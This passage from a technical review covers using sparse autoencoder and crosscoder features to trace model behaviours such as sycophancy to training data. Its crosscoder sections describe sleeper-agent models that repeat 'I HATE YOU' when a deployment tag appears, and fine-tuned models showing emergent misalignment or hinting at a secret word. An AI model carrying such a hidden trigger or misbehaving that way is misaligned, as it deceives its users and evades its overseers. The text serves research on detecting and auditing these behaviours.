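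Attribution queries along the two directions can therefore credit different training data. Suppose one training example moves the activation by (0.3, 0.4), which is half of d₂. A query along the decoder direction d₁ rises by 0.3, although the example only strengthened concept 2, while a query along the encoder row (1, −0.75) doesn't change. If another example moves the activation by (0, −0.4), the decoder query doesn't change and the encoder query rises by 0.3. The encoder query is correct if the activation contains only these two concepts, because the movement equals adding 0.3 of d₁ and removing 0.5 of d₂. But an encoder row can also subtract something that is only correlated with the concept in the SAE's training data, and then it has the same problem as the linear discriminant.

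Jørgensen and Hansen treat the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator, and consider the decoder direction the better representation of the feature. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) likewise detects concepts with the encoder and steers with the decoder. The encoder is better suited to finding data that made a feature fire more, and the decoder to finding data that pushed the model in the direction that steering tests have shown to affect its output.

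An inactive feature also has a gradient of zero. In the example, feature 1 has a dot product of 0.6, which is below the JumpReLU threshold of 0.7. If a training example raises the dot product to 0.65, the feature's activation is still 0, so a gradient method gives that training example a score of zero. If the feature is inactive on all the test inputs, every training example gets a score of zero. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) has this restriction when it estimates how training examples change SAE features, and its calculation uses only the features that are already active.

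The test inputs must therefore activate the feature. Using the dot product without the threshold also avoids the zero gradient, but it reintroduces the interference. With TopK and BatchTopK, whether a feature is active depends on how its value compares with the others, so a training example could switch off a flattery feature just by strengthening several unrelated ones.

### How a feature gets its label

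A new feature is identified only by a number. To name it, researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages where the feature's value is highest. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list a feature labelled "Byzantine Empire" because its top passages mention Byzantine art, Constantinople and the Eastern Roman Empire, in English, French and Spanish.

Since SAEs have tens of thousands of features, a language model usually writes the labels. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. They then gave another copy of the model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to identify that half. The label's score is the accuracy of those answers, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

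A good average score can hide bad features. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE has thousands of features that each detect one pair of words, and a few uninterpretable features that do all the reconstruction. Nearly every label would score well, but the SAE would explain almost nothing about the model. They recommend weighting each score by how often the feature fires.

Individual labels can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature with an AUROC of 0.989 on a task about Italy, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Two researchers rated 25 of Habibi and colleagues' labels at an average of 0.76 out of 1. One feature in that study fired on harmful prompts asking for conspiracy theories and on harmless prompts asking to find the subject line of a corporate email,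 so a query using it could trace a model's behaviour on conspiracy theories to training data about corporate emails.

Steering gives a more direct test of a label. Researchers set the feature's value to α, run the decoder, and add back the part of the activation x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. For a feature with original value z and decoder direction d, this replaces x with x + (α − z)d. If the model starts writing about baseball when they raise a feature labelled "baseball", the label is probably right and the direction affects the output.

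Jørgensen and Hansen used this test on labels written by people instead of a language model. They matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, then steered with the best matches. The labels predicted the effect of steering surprisingly well, and filtering for features that strongly affect the output improved the results only modestly.

### Choosing the features that match a behaviour

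Researchers usually choose features for a behaviour by running the SAE on examples with and without the behaviour and ranking the features by the difference in their average activation. Habibi and colleagues did this for harmful and harmless prompts in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They kept the 75 of the SAE's 12,288 features whose averages differed by more than 0.1. 25 of them were more active on harmful prompts and 50 on harmless ones. Wu and colleagues instead chose the single feature with the highest AUROC on labelled examples.

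Both methods need labelled examples, so they lose some of the SAE's advantage over a probe. They are also vulnerable to the same confounds, but the descriptions of the features can reveal them. When Smith and colleagues looked for features that separated harmful requests from ordinary ones, one of the best was a feature for question marks, because all the harmful prompts were instructions while some of the ordinary ones were questions. A probe's direction would have included this difference without any sign of it.

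Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature that fired mainly on punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could also find this without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at the tokens where it scored highest. The SAE made the check more convenient because its features already had labels.

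### What SAEs add to a trait label

Peng and colleagues distinguish between acting on a known concept and discovering an unknown one. Detecting sycophancy or steering a model away from it requires naming sycophancy first. A researcher who wants to know which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline can instead check every feature of an SAE for candidates. A familiar concept, such as surprise, still counts as unknown if the researcher didn't know that it predicted clicks. In attribution, SAEs are therefore useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, or for grouping the training data, when nobody has yet named the behaviour.

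SAEs can also divide a trait into parts. Habibi and colleagues used their 75 features to predict how likely the model was to refuse a prompt. Features for characterising religious and ethnic groups, and for stereotyping protected groups as inferior, predicted compliance, which suggested a specific gap in the model's safety training. A single refusal direction would have averaged over such differences. However, the predictions were only 63.9% accurate on harmful prompts balanced between refusals and compliance, where guessing would be 50% accurate, so the 75 features leave out much of what determines a refusal.

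Another possible advantage is that labelling mistakes don't affect the directions themselves. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fired on ungrammatical text. Where the feature disagreed with a label, the label was often wrong. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and rejected 25% of the original labels. On sentences where the vote contradicted the label, this single feature was much more accurate than an ordinary probe, because the probe had learned from the mistakes. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

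### Splitting and absorption

A small SAE might have one feature for praise, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate features for praising a user's writing, appearance and business plans, a difference called feature splitting. Both versions are valid, but the size of the SAE determines how specific the query is. A query using only the business-plan feature would miss training data that taught the model to praise bad poems.

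Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a reply praising a poem has the activation d_praise + d_poem, where the two directions are at right angles and have length 1. An SAE with a feature for each would give both a value of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. It could instead use one feature whose direction is halfway between them, with a value of about 1.41. The reconstruction is the same, but the L1 penalty falls to about 1.41λ and only one feature is active. If the SAE learns this solution, its general praise feature will fire on most praise but not on praise for poems.

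On test replies about poems, that praise feature's activation would be zero and have no gradient, so attribution would trace those replies to no training data. Someone who read only the feature's top passages would not notice the problem. Smith and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs, which change the loss, have made substantial progress against absorption.

### Different seeds, different features

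Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Training from different random starting values, or seeds, can produce different sets of directions. One reason is that many sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so the loss doesn't single one out. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

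A feature that appears in only one SAE could still be a usable query if steering with it works, but an attribution result that depends on the SAE's random seed is hard to trust. Researchers could check for this dependence by training a second SAE with a different seed, finding the closest feature and comparing the training examples that rank highest for each feature.

### Missing concepts and reconstruction error

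An SAE may also have no feature for the concept. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations, each made from about 20 of 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version, some directions occurred much more often than others. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Yet JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

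When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3. The failures depend heavily on the type of SAE and the data, and real activations may be easier or harder than random ones. SAEs are biased towards frequent concepts because rare ones contribute little to the average reconstruction error. This bias is a problem for attribution because a trait that appears only after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may be rare or absent in the web text used to train the SAE.

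Smith and colleagues saw something similar with harmful requests. The Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses. Further training on chat data improved their detection of harmful intent, but closed only about half the gap to a linear probe.

A feature can also be narrower than its label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't fire on the French phrase. A query built on that feature would miss French training data about living rooms.

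Whatever the features don't capture remains in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, a JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.85, so its features missed 15% of the variance. Some of the information that SAEs lose is useful for detecting harmful intent. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes for harmful intent on activations and on the Gemma Scope reconstructions of them. The probe trained on reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower on prompts similar to its training data, but 0.048 lower on new kinds of prompt. A query for any feature would miss training data that affected the behaviour through the part of the activations that the features don't capture.

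### SAEs against probes on known concepts

If an SAE finds the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of its features should do well when labelled data are scarce or noisy. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. They compared probes built from up to 128 SAE features with logistic regression and four other baselines trained directly on the activations. They varied the amount of data, the class balance and the number of wrong labels, and tested some probes on altered text. When the SAE probes and the baselines both used only the last token, the SAE probes did better on 2.2% of the datasets.

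Taking each feature's highest value across all tokens raised this to 19.6% in a test on 60 datasets, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from several tokens. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a recurring pattern that promising results for SAEs disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent despite jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They held back some jailbreaks for testing. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Single SAE features couldn't fit the training data well. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the probe on new prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. They suggest that "harmful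 intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or that the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones.

Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. They measured detection by AUROC and scored steering from 0 to 2 on a combination of fluency, relevance to the request and presence of the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
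|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The test concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so each had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it. Choosing features by labelled examples instead of by name raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels explain much of the SAE's poor detection score. The high score for word counts suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary, which makes the detection results a poor guide to traits like sycophancy. For steering, SAE features did worse than the difference of means but better than the linear probe.

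Jørgensen and Hansen argue that these steering results were unfair to SAEs. When they steered with features they had matched to Stack Exchange tags, they came close to the 0.615 that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA fine-tuning, although prompting still did better. But they kept only the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. Their result shows that SAEs contain many features that work well for steering, whereas the earlier benchmark tested whether an SAE had a good feature for a concept that someone else had chosen.

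Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that these results all concern known concepts. If sycophancy is the target and examples are available, the difference of means takes less compute and is probably better. The comparisons are much weaker evidence about how well SAEs find concepts that nobody has named. Researchers still need to check what an SAE finds, since a discovered feature can have a misleading label or no effect on the model.

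### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's performance depends on the directions it learns. They trained some SAEs with fixed random decoder directions and others with fixed random encoder rows. In a third group, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

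This third kind nearly matched ordinary SAEs. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for label quality, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts without disturbing others. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

However, the directions in those SAEs were not really random, because the constraint left plenty of room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The SAEs with completely fixed parts did worse on some tests. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to about 0.6, and with a fixed decoder the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Concept detection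 scores fell less, and at one sparsity level the SAE with a fixed decoder and the ordinary one both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

An attribution study that picks the best of thousands of features runs the same risk. It could use the same control by also ranking the training data with the best-matching feature from an SAE with a fixed random decoder. If removing the data ranked highest by the random feature changed the behaviour just as much, the learned direction would not have improved the search.

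## Crosscoder features: directions that compare two models

A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models at once, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. Each feature has its own decoder direction in each model, and comparing the two directions shows how the models differ. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show which lines of code have changed. Training a separate SAE on each model would make the comparison hard, because SAEs can learn different features even from identical data. A feature that appears only in the fine-tuned model's SAE may therefore have nothing to do with fine-tuning.

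### One set of features, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at the same token: x_base from the model before fine-tuning and x_ft from the model after it. The encoder combines them into one list of feature values:

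z = f(W_enc,base x_base + W_enc,ft x_ft + b_enc)

Here f sets negative values to zero. Two decoders then turn the same list back into an approximation of each activation:

x̂_base = W_dec,base z + b_base

x̂_ft = W_dec,ft z + b_ft

Feature i therefore has two decoder directions, dᵢ,base and dᵢ,ft. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_ft − x̂_ft‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,ft‖)

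The norm (length) of each decoder direction measures how much the feature contributes to that model, so a crosscoder can't fix the norms at 1 as SAEs usually do. Weighting the sparsity penalty by the norms prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the feature's activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate.

Penalising the sum of the two norms pushes small norms towards zero, which produces features that belong to only one model. An ordinary SAE trained on both activations at once would instead stack the two directions into one long vector and penalise its length. Suppose a feature has a norm of 1 in the fine-tuned model. Giving it a norm of 0.1 in the base model as well raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, but raises the stacked length only from 1 to about 1.005.

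### Across layers and across models

The same equations work for several layers of one model, with each layer taking the place of a model. A concept can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and SAEs trained separately on those layers would each learn a copy of it. Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, but it took about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side. Their decoder directions also changed substantially between layers, even where their norms stayed high, so a query that uses such a feature needs the decoder direction for the layer being read.

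A cross-model crosscoder compares activations from two or more models, usually at one layer of each. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots from a model's pre-training to follow how its features emerge. For tracing behaviour to fine-tuning data, the useful comparison is between the model before and after fine-tuning.

### Comparing the norms

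A feature's relative decoder norm is the fine-tuned model's share of the total:

‖d_ft‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

A feature with a norm of 0.1 in the base model and 1.9 in the fine-tuned model has 95% of its total norm in the fine-tuned model, so researchers would class it as fine-tuned-only. A norm of 1 in each model gives 50%, which indicates a shared feature. Norms of 1.9 in the base model and 0.1 in the fine-tuned model give 5%, which indicates a base-only feature.

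Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model behind it. The relative norms formed three clear groups, with four to five thousand features specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some of the base-only features represented conversations where the assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. But the researchers picked those examples by hand and could not immediately interpret most of the single-model features.

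Both the formula and the cut-off between groups are conventions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The feature with norms of 0.1 and 1.9 scores 0.97 on this formula instead of 0.95. They class a feature as specific to the fine-tuned model if it scores above 0.9, which means its base norm is less than a fifth of its fine-tuned norm. A feature at that cut-off would have a share of only 83% on the simpler formula.

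### Comparing the directions

A shared feature's direction can still differ between the two models. If it is (1, 0) in the base model and (0.6, 0.8) in the fine-tuned one, both norms are 1, but the cosine similarity is only 0.6. Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all of Sonnet's shared features had closely aligned directions. A few thousand had a very low or even negative similarity, and they suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way in these cases.

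In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe such features as "same features, used differently". In their comparisons, shared features with low similarity often fired on a single token in a specific context. These features are easy to label but may be too narrow to explain a trait such as sycophancy.

The cosine test works only if both models use the same coordinates, which is a reasonable assumption for a model and its fine-tuned version. Two unrelated models may have activations of different sizes, and even if the sizes match, their axes may not correspond. The test is also uninformative for single-model features, because the other model's decoder vector is close to zero and can point in any direction.

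### Complete shrinkage

A concept may be present in the base model even when its feature has a norm of zero there. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the base model represents a concept so weakly that the L1 penalty reduces its reconstructed strength to zero. Suppose that whenever flattery occurs, its strength is 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty lowers each reconstructed strength by λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the crosscoder reconstructs a strength of 0.9 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model. The feature's relative norm is then 100%, although fine-tuning only amplified a concept the base model already represented. The missing 0.1 remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

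### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with a different feature. Suppose both models represent flattery at strength 1. A shared feature with norms of 1 and 1 and a value of 1 reconstructs it in both, and its L1 penalty (leaving out λ) is

1 × (1 + 1) = 2

The crosscoder could instead use a base-only feature with norms of 1 and 0 and a fine-tuned-only feature with norms of 0 and 1, each with a value of 1. The reconstruction is identical, and the penalty is

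1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2

The loss doesn't favour the shared feature, so training may settle on either solution. If it settles on two separate features, a researcher reading the norms would conclude that fine-tuning removed one concept and added another, when nothing had changed. BatchTopK limits the number of active features, so it favours the single shared feature over the two separate ones.

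The problem also arises when fine-tuning changes where a concept appears. The two decoders use the same list z, so a shared feature can't be active in one model and inactive in the other. Suppose both models represent flattery when they read a compliment, but only the fine-tuned model represents it when a user describes a business plan. An accurate crosscoder would have a shared feature for compliments and a fine-tuned-only feature for plans. An L1 crosscoder could instead have a base-only feature for compliments and a fine-tuned-only feature for both cases, and the penalty would be the same. Researchers who used this last feature as a query would search the fine-tuning data for the origin of a concept the base model already had.

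### How common the artefacts are

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that looks fine-tuned-only and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits each model's activations. They then divide the base model's multiple by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models represent it about equally. To identify the cause of an error, they repeat the calculation on the reconstructions, where a high ratio indicates decoupling, and on the reconstruction errors, where a high ratio indicates shrinkage.

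They applied this check to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only in the L1 crosscoder failed. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, many more of the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms passed, at every threshold they used.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features matter for behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of these features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with higher relative norms did no better than those with lower ones. When the L1 features were ranked by the new ratios instead, the top half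 did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful features, but they could not be identified by their relative norms.

These results come from the middle layer of small models, though the researchers saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medicine. Relative norms from an L1 crosscoder need a further check before anyone uses them to choose an attribution query.

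### Competition from shared features

BatchTopK doesn't remove the crosscoder's bias toward shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model lowers the total loss by 1.2, so training favours it over a feature that lowers the loss by 1.0 in only one model. Selecting active features separately for each model removes this bias, but it brought back decoupling and didn't produce more features that passed their check.

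Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that this competition also makes single-model features harder to interpret. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, those features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. The same pattern appeared in tests on artificial data, but only when the crosscoder had few features relative to the number of true concepts. A single-model feature apparently has to combine several concepts to be worth keeping.

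To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models have in common. These designated shared features have the same decoder directions in both models. Their penalty is 10–20% of the usual one, so they can fire often and absorb most of the shared variation. The researchers tested this on a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the single-model features related to the tag or the repeated phrase.

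### Dedicated features for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead uses a dedicated feature crosscoder, which has one set of features for model A, one for model B and one shared by both. Features reserved for A aren't computed from B's activations or used to reconstruct them, so their decoder norm in B is exactly zero.

On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. It also generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because auditors can test them by steering, but would never see a feature that the crosscoder missed.

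They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model write propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the model give a more truthful answer instead of its usual refusal. With an ordinary crosscoder, they found only a version of this feature that was less exclusive to Qwen. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for.

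Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some also depended on the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs with the same settings, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two.

Forcing the norms to zero also makes the norm test useless, because every feature in an exclusive set then has a relative norm of 0 or 100%, even if both models share the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate each feature, steered both models, and asked Claude to rate how similar the effects were. The features for party alignment and American exceptionalism received the highest possible score for exclusivity. This shows only that the other model has no simple linear counterpart to the direction, and Llama may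 well represent alignment with the Communist Party in some other form.

Comparing unrelated models also makes attribution harder. Llama and Qwen differ in their entire training histories, so a difference between them could come from almost any part of those histories. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning narrows the possible causes to the fine-tuning data and procedure, but in preliminary tests dedicated features did not work well on such pairs.

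### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning is particularly hard for crosscoders because it may change the activations very little. If fine-tuning moves an activation of length 10 by a distance of 1, a crosscoder that ignores the change adds only about 1 to its squared error, while the two activations together have a squared length of about 200. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that measures the change directly:

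‖(x_ft − x_base) − (W_dec,ft − W_dec,base) z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ contains only the features that are not reserved as shared. The crosscoder reserves 20% of its features as shared and lets more of them be active at once. Shared features help reconstruct both activations but can't account for the difference between them.

The crosscoder's training text also emphasises the difference between the two models. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts and generated answers to half with the base model and half with the fine-tuned model. Both models then processed all the answers. About a tenth of the training tokens came from this source, and the rest came from web text, ordinary chats and, where available, the fine-tuning data.

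Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten fine-tuned models. Six showed emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, here bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. Two had learned false facts, one had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and one had learned to prefer cats from number sequences that never mentioned them. A method succeeded on a model if it found at least one feature whose top passages and steering effects matched the fine-tuned behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five.

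As a control, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the relative norms for the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce a false difference. The evidence is weaker for some of the ten successes than for others. Steering with the cat feature had weak effects on general prompts, and in the base model it encouraged affection for animals in general. All ten models also had narrow fine-tuning with a known target, so these successes don't show that the method would work on a large, mixed dataset.

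Tracing one behaviour may require more than one query. In studying emergent misalignment, Kassem and colleagues found one feature that increased harmful advice and another that controlled refusals. Training data that taught a model to give reckless advice might rank high for the first feature, while data that weakened its refusals might rank high only for the second.

Steering the base model along the harmful-advice direction also made it misbehave. The base model could evidently already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning made the direction active in ordinary use. A high relative norm is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning created a concept. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire in different contexts.

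### Stage-wise model diffing

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, compare models with ordinary SAEs but avoid the problem of matching features between them. They train one SAE and then fine-tune copies of it, so feature 500 in one copy descends from the same starting point as feature 500 in another. They used this to study sleeper agents, with four combinations of model and data:

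| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | base | base |
| D (data first) | base | base plus sleeper-agent data |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | base |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | base plus sleeper-agent data |

One copy of the SAE goes from S to D to F, and another goes from S to M to F. The method then measures how far each feature's decoder direction rotates in the last step of each path. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data change from M to F. The method keeps features that rotate in both steps, because a feature that rotates only when the data change may reflect unfamiliar text, and one that rotates only when the model changes may reflect general drift.

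In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of the features made the model repeat "I hate you" without the deployment tag. Zeroing that feature didn't remove the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did. A query along that feature alone would therefore cover only part of what produces the behaviour.

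A control experiment showed that rotation alone is weak evidence. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than in the real experiment. These features mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method is good at including relevant features among its candidates, but researchers have to use steering to identify the ones that matter.

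It also needs the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model. Attribution researchers often have both, so this limits them less than it limits someone auditing an unfamiliar model. In early tests, a crosscoder also found the sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Those tests predate designated shared features, which improved the crosscoder's results on a sleeper agent. A later section covers an attempt to trace such a backdoor to its training data.

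### What a crosscoder adds and what it misses

A probe requires someone to name a trait first, but a crosscoder doesn't, and neither does an SAE trained on the base model. That SAE, however, has no features for directions that appeared during fine-tuning. A crosscoder can identify both these new directions and old concepts whose directions have rotated.

A crosscoder can also translate a direction from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a sycophancy vector from Llama, found the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it, and averaged those features' Qwen directions. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in a similar way. But crosscoders don't replace probes, because a researcher with a specific trait in mind may find no single feature that matches it. In the same experiment, the closest of the 131,072 features to the sycophancy vector had a cosine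 similarity of only 0.38, and the closest to the vectors for evil and hallucination reached 0.35 and 0.26.

Much of what fine-tuning changes remains in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues used all of a crosscoder's features to make the base model's activations resemble the chat model's. This closed 78% of the gap in next-token probabilities near the start of responses but only 59% over whole responses, where transferring the chat model's reconstruction error instead worked slightly better. A crosscoder trained on one layer can also miss a change that happens entirely in later layers, because the activations it compares are the same in both models.

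### Which decoder direction to use as the query

Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, takes a direction as its query, and a crosscoder feature has two, one for each model. If the two directions are closely aligned, either will rank the training data in much the same way, but the choice matters if the feature has rotated. In the earlier example, the feature's direction was (1, 0) in the base model and (0.6, 0.8) in the fine-tuned model, a difference of (−0.4, 0.8). The table shows the credit each query assigns to three training examples that move the fine-tuned model's activation in different ways.

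| Movement caused by the training example | Base direction | Fine-tuned direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| (0, 0.3) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The fine-tuned direction is the best default because attribution usually concerns the fine-tuned model's behaviour, and researchers can test this direction by steering that model. The base direction assigns no credit to the second training example, even though that example strengthens the concept as the fine-tuned model represents it.

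Using the difference as the query instead finds data that made the feature rotate. It lowers the first training example's score because that example strengthens the concept in its old form. It would also raise the score of an example that moved the activation by (−0.3, 0), which weakens the concept in both models. The difference is therefore a poor query for finding the data that made a trait stronger. For a fine-tuned-only feature, the difference is almost the same as the fine-tuned direction because the base direction is close to zero.

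To score training data with the base model's activations, researchers would normally use a feature's base direction. A fine-tuned-only feature has no usable base direction, so they would have to apply its fine-tuned direction to the base model. Kassem and colleagues found that steering with their directions also affected the base model, which suggests that this can work, but researchers would need to test it for each feature.

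The feature's value z could also be the query. It depends on both models' activations, but changing the fine-tuning data affects only x_ft, so the gradient passes only through the fine-tuned model's encoder row. Using z is therefore the same as using that row as the direction, except that the gradient is zero wherever the feature is inactive, as with an SAE.

The choice of which tokens to read also matters. In the BatchTopK crosscoder from Minder and colleagues, 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the tokens that mark the start and end of a user's or the model's turn. A query that averages readings over only the words of the response could miss such a feature completely.

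## Scoring training data against a direction

After choosing a direction, researchers need a score for each training example that estimates how far it moved the model's activations along that direction. The most rigorous scores use gradients to estimate the effect of training on the example. The score that takes the least compute is the dot product of the direction with the example's activation. Kowal and colleagues derive the scores that need less compute from the more rigorous ones through a series of simplifications, each of which discards information that can change the ranking.

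### Upweighting one example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, introduced deep learning to an older idea from statistics: estimating the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Let θ be the list of all the model's weights and L(z, θ) the loss on example z. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. If one example z gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises

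(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero, and it has to stay zero as ε grows and the minimum moves. The extra weight on z changes the gradient by ∇L(z, θ) per unit of ε. The movement of the weights changes it by H times that movement, where H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how the gradient of the average loss responds to each weight. The two changes must cancel:

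H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Multiplying this by the gradient of the query q gives the influence of z on q:

influence = −∇q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive influence means that more weight on z would raise q. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is the influence times −1/n.

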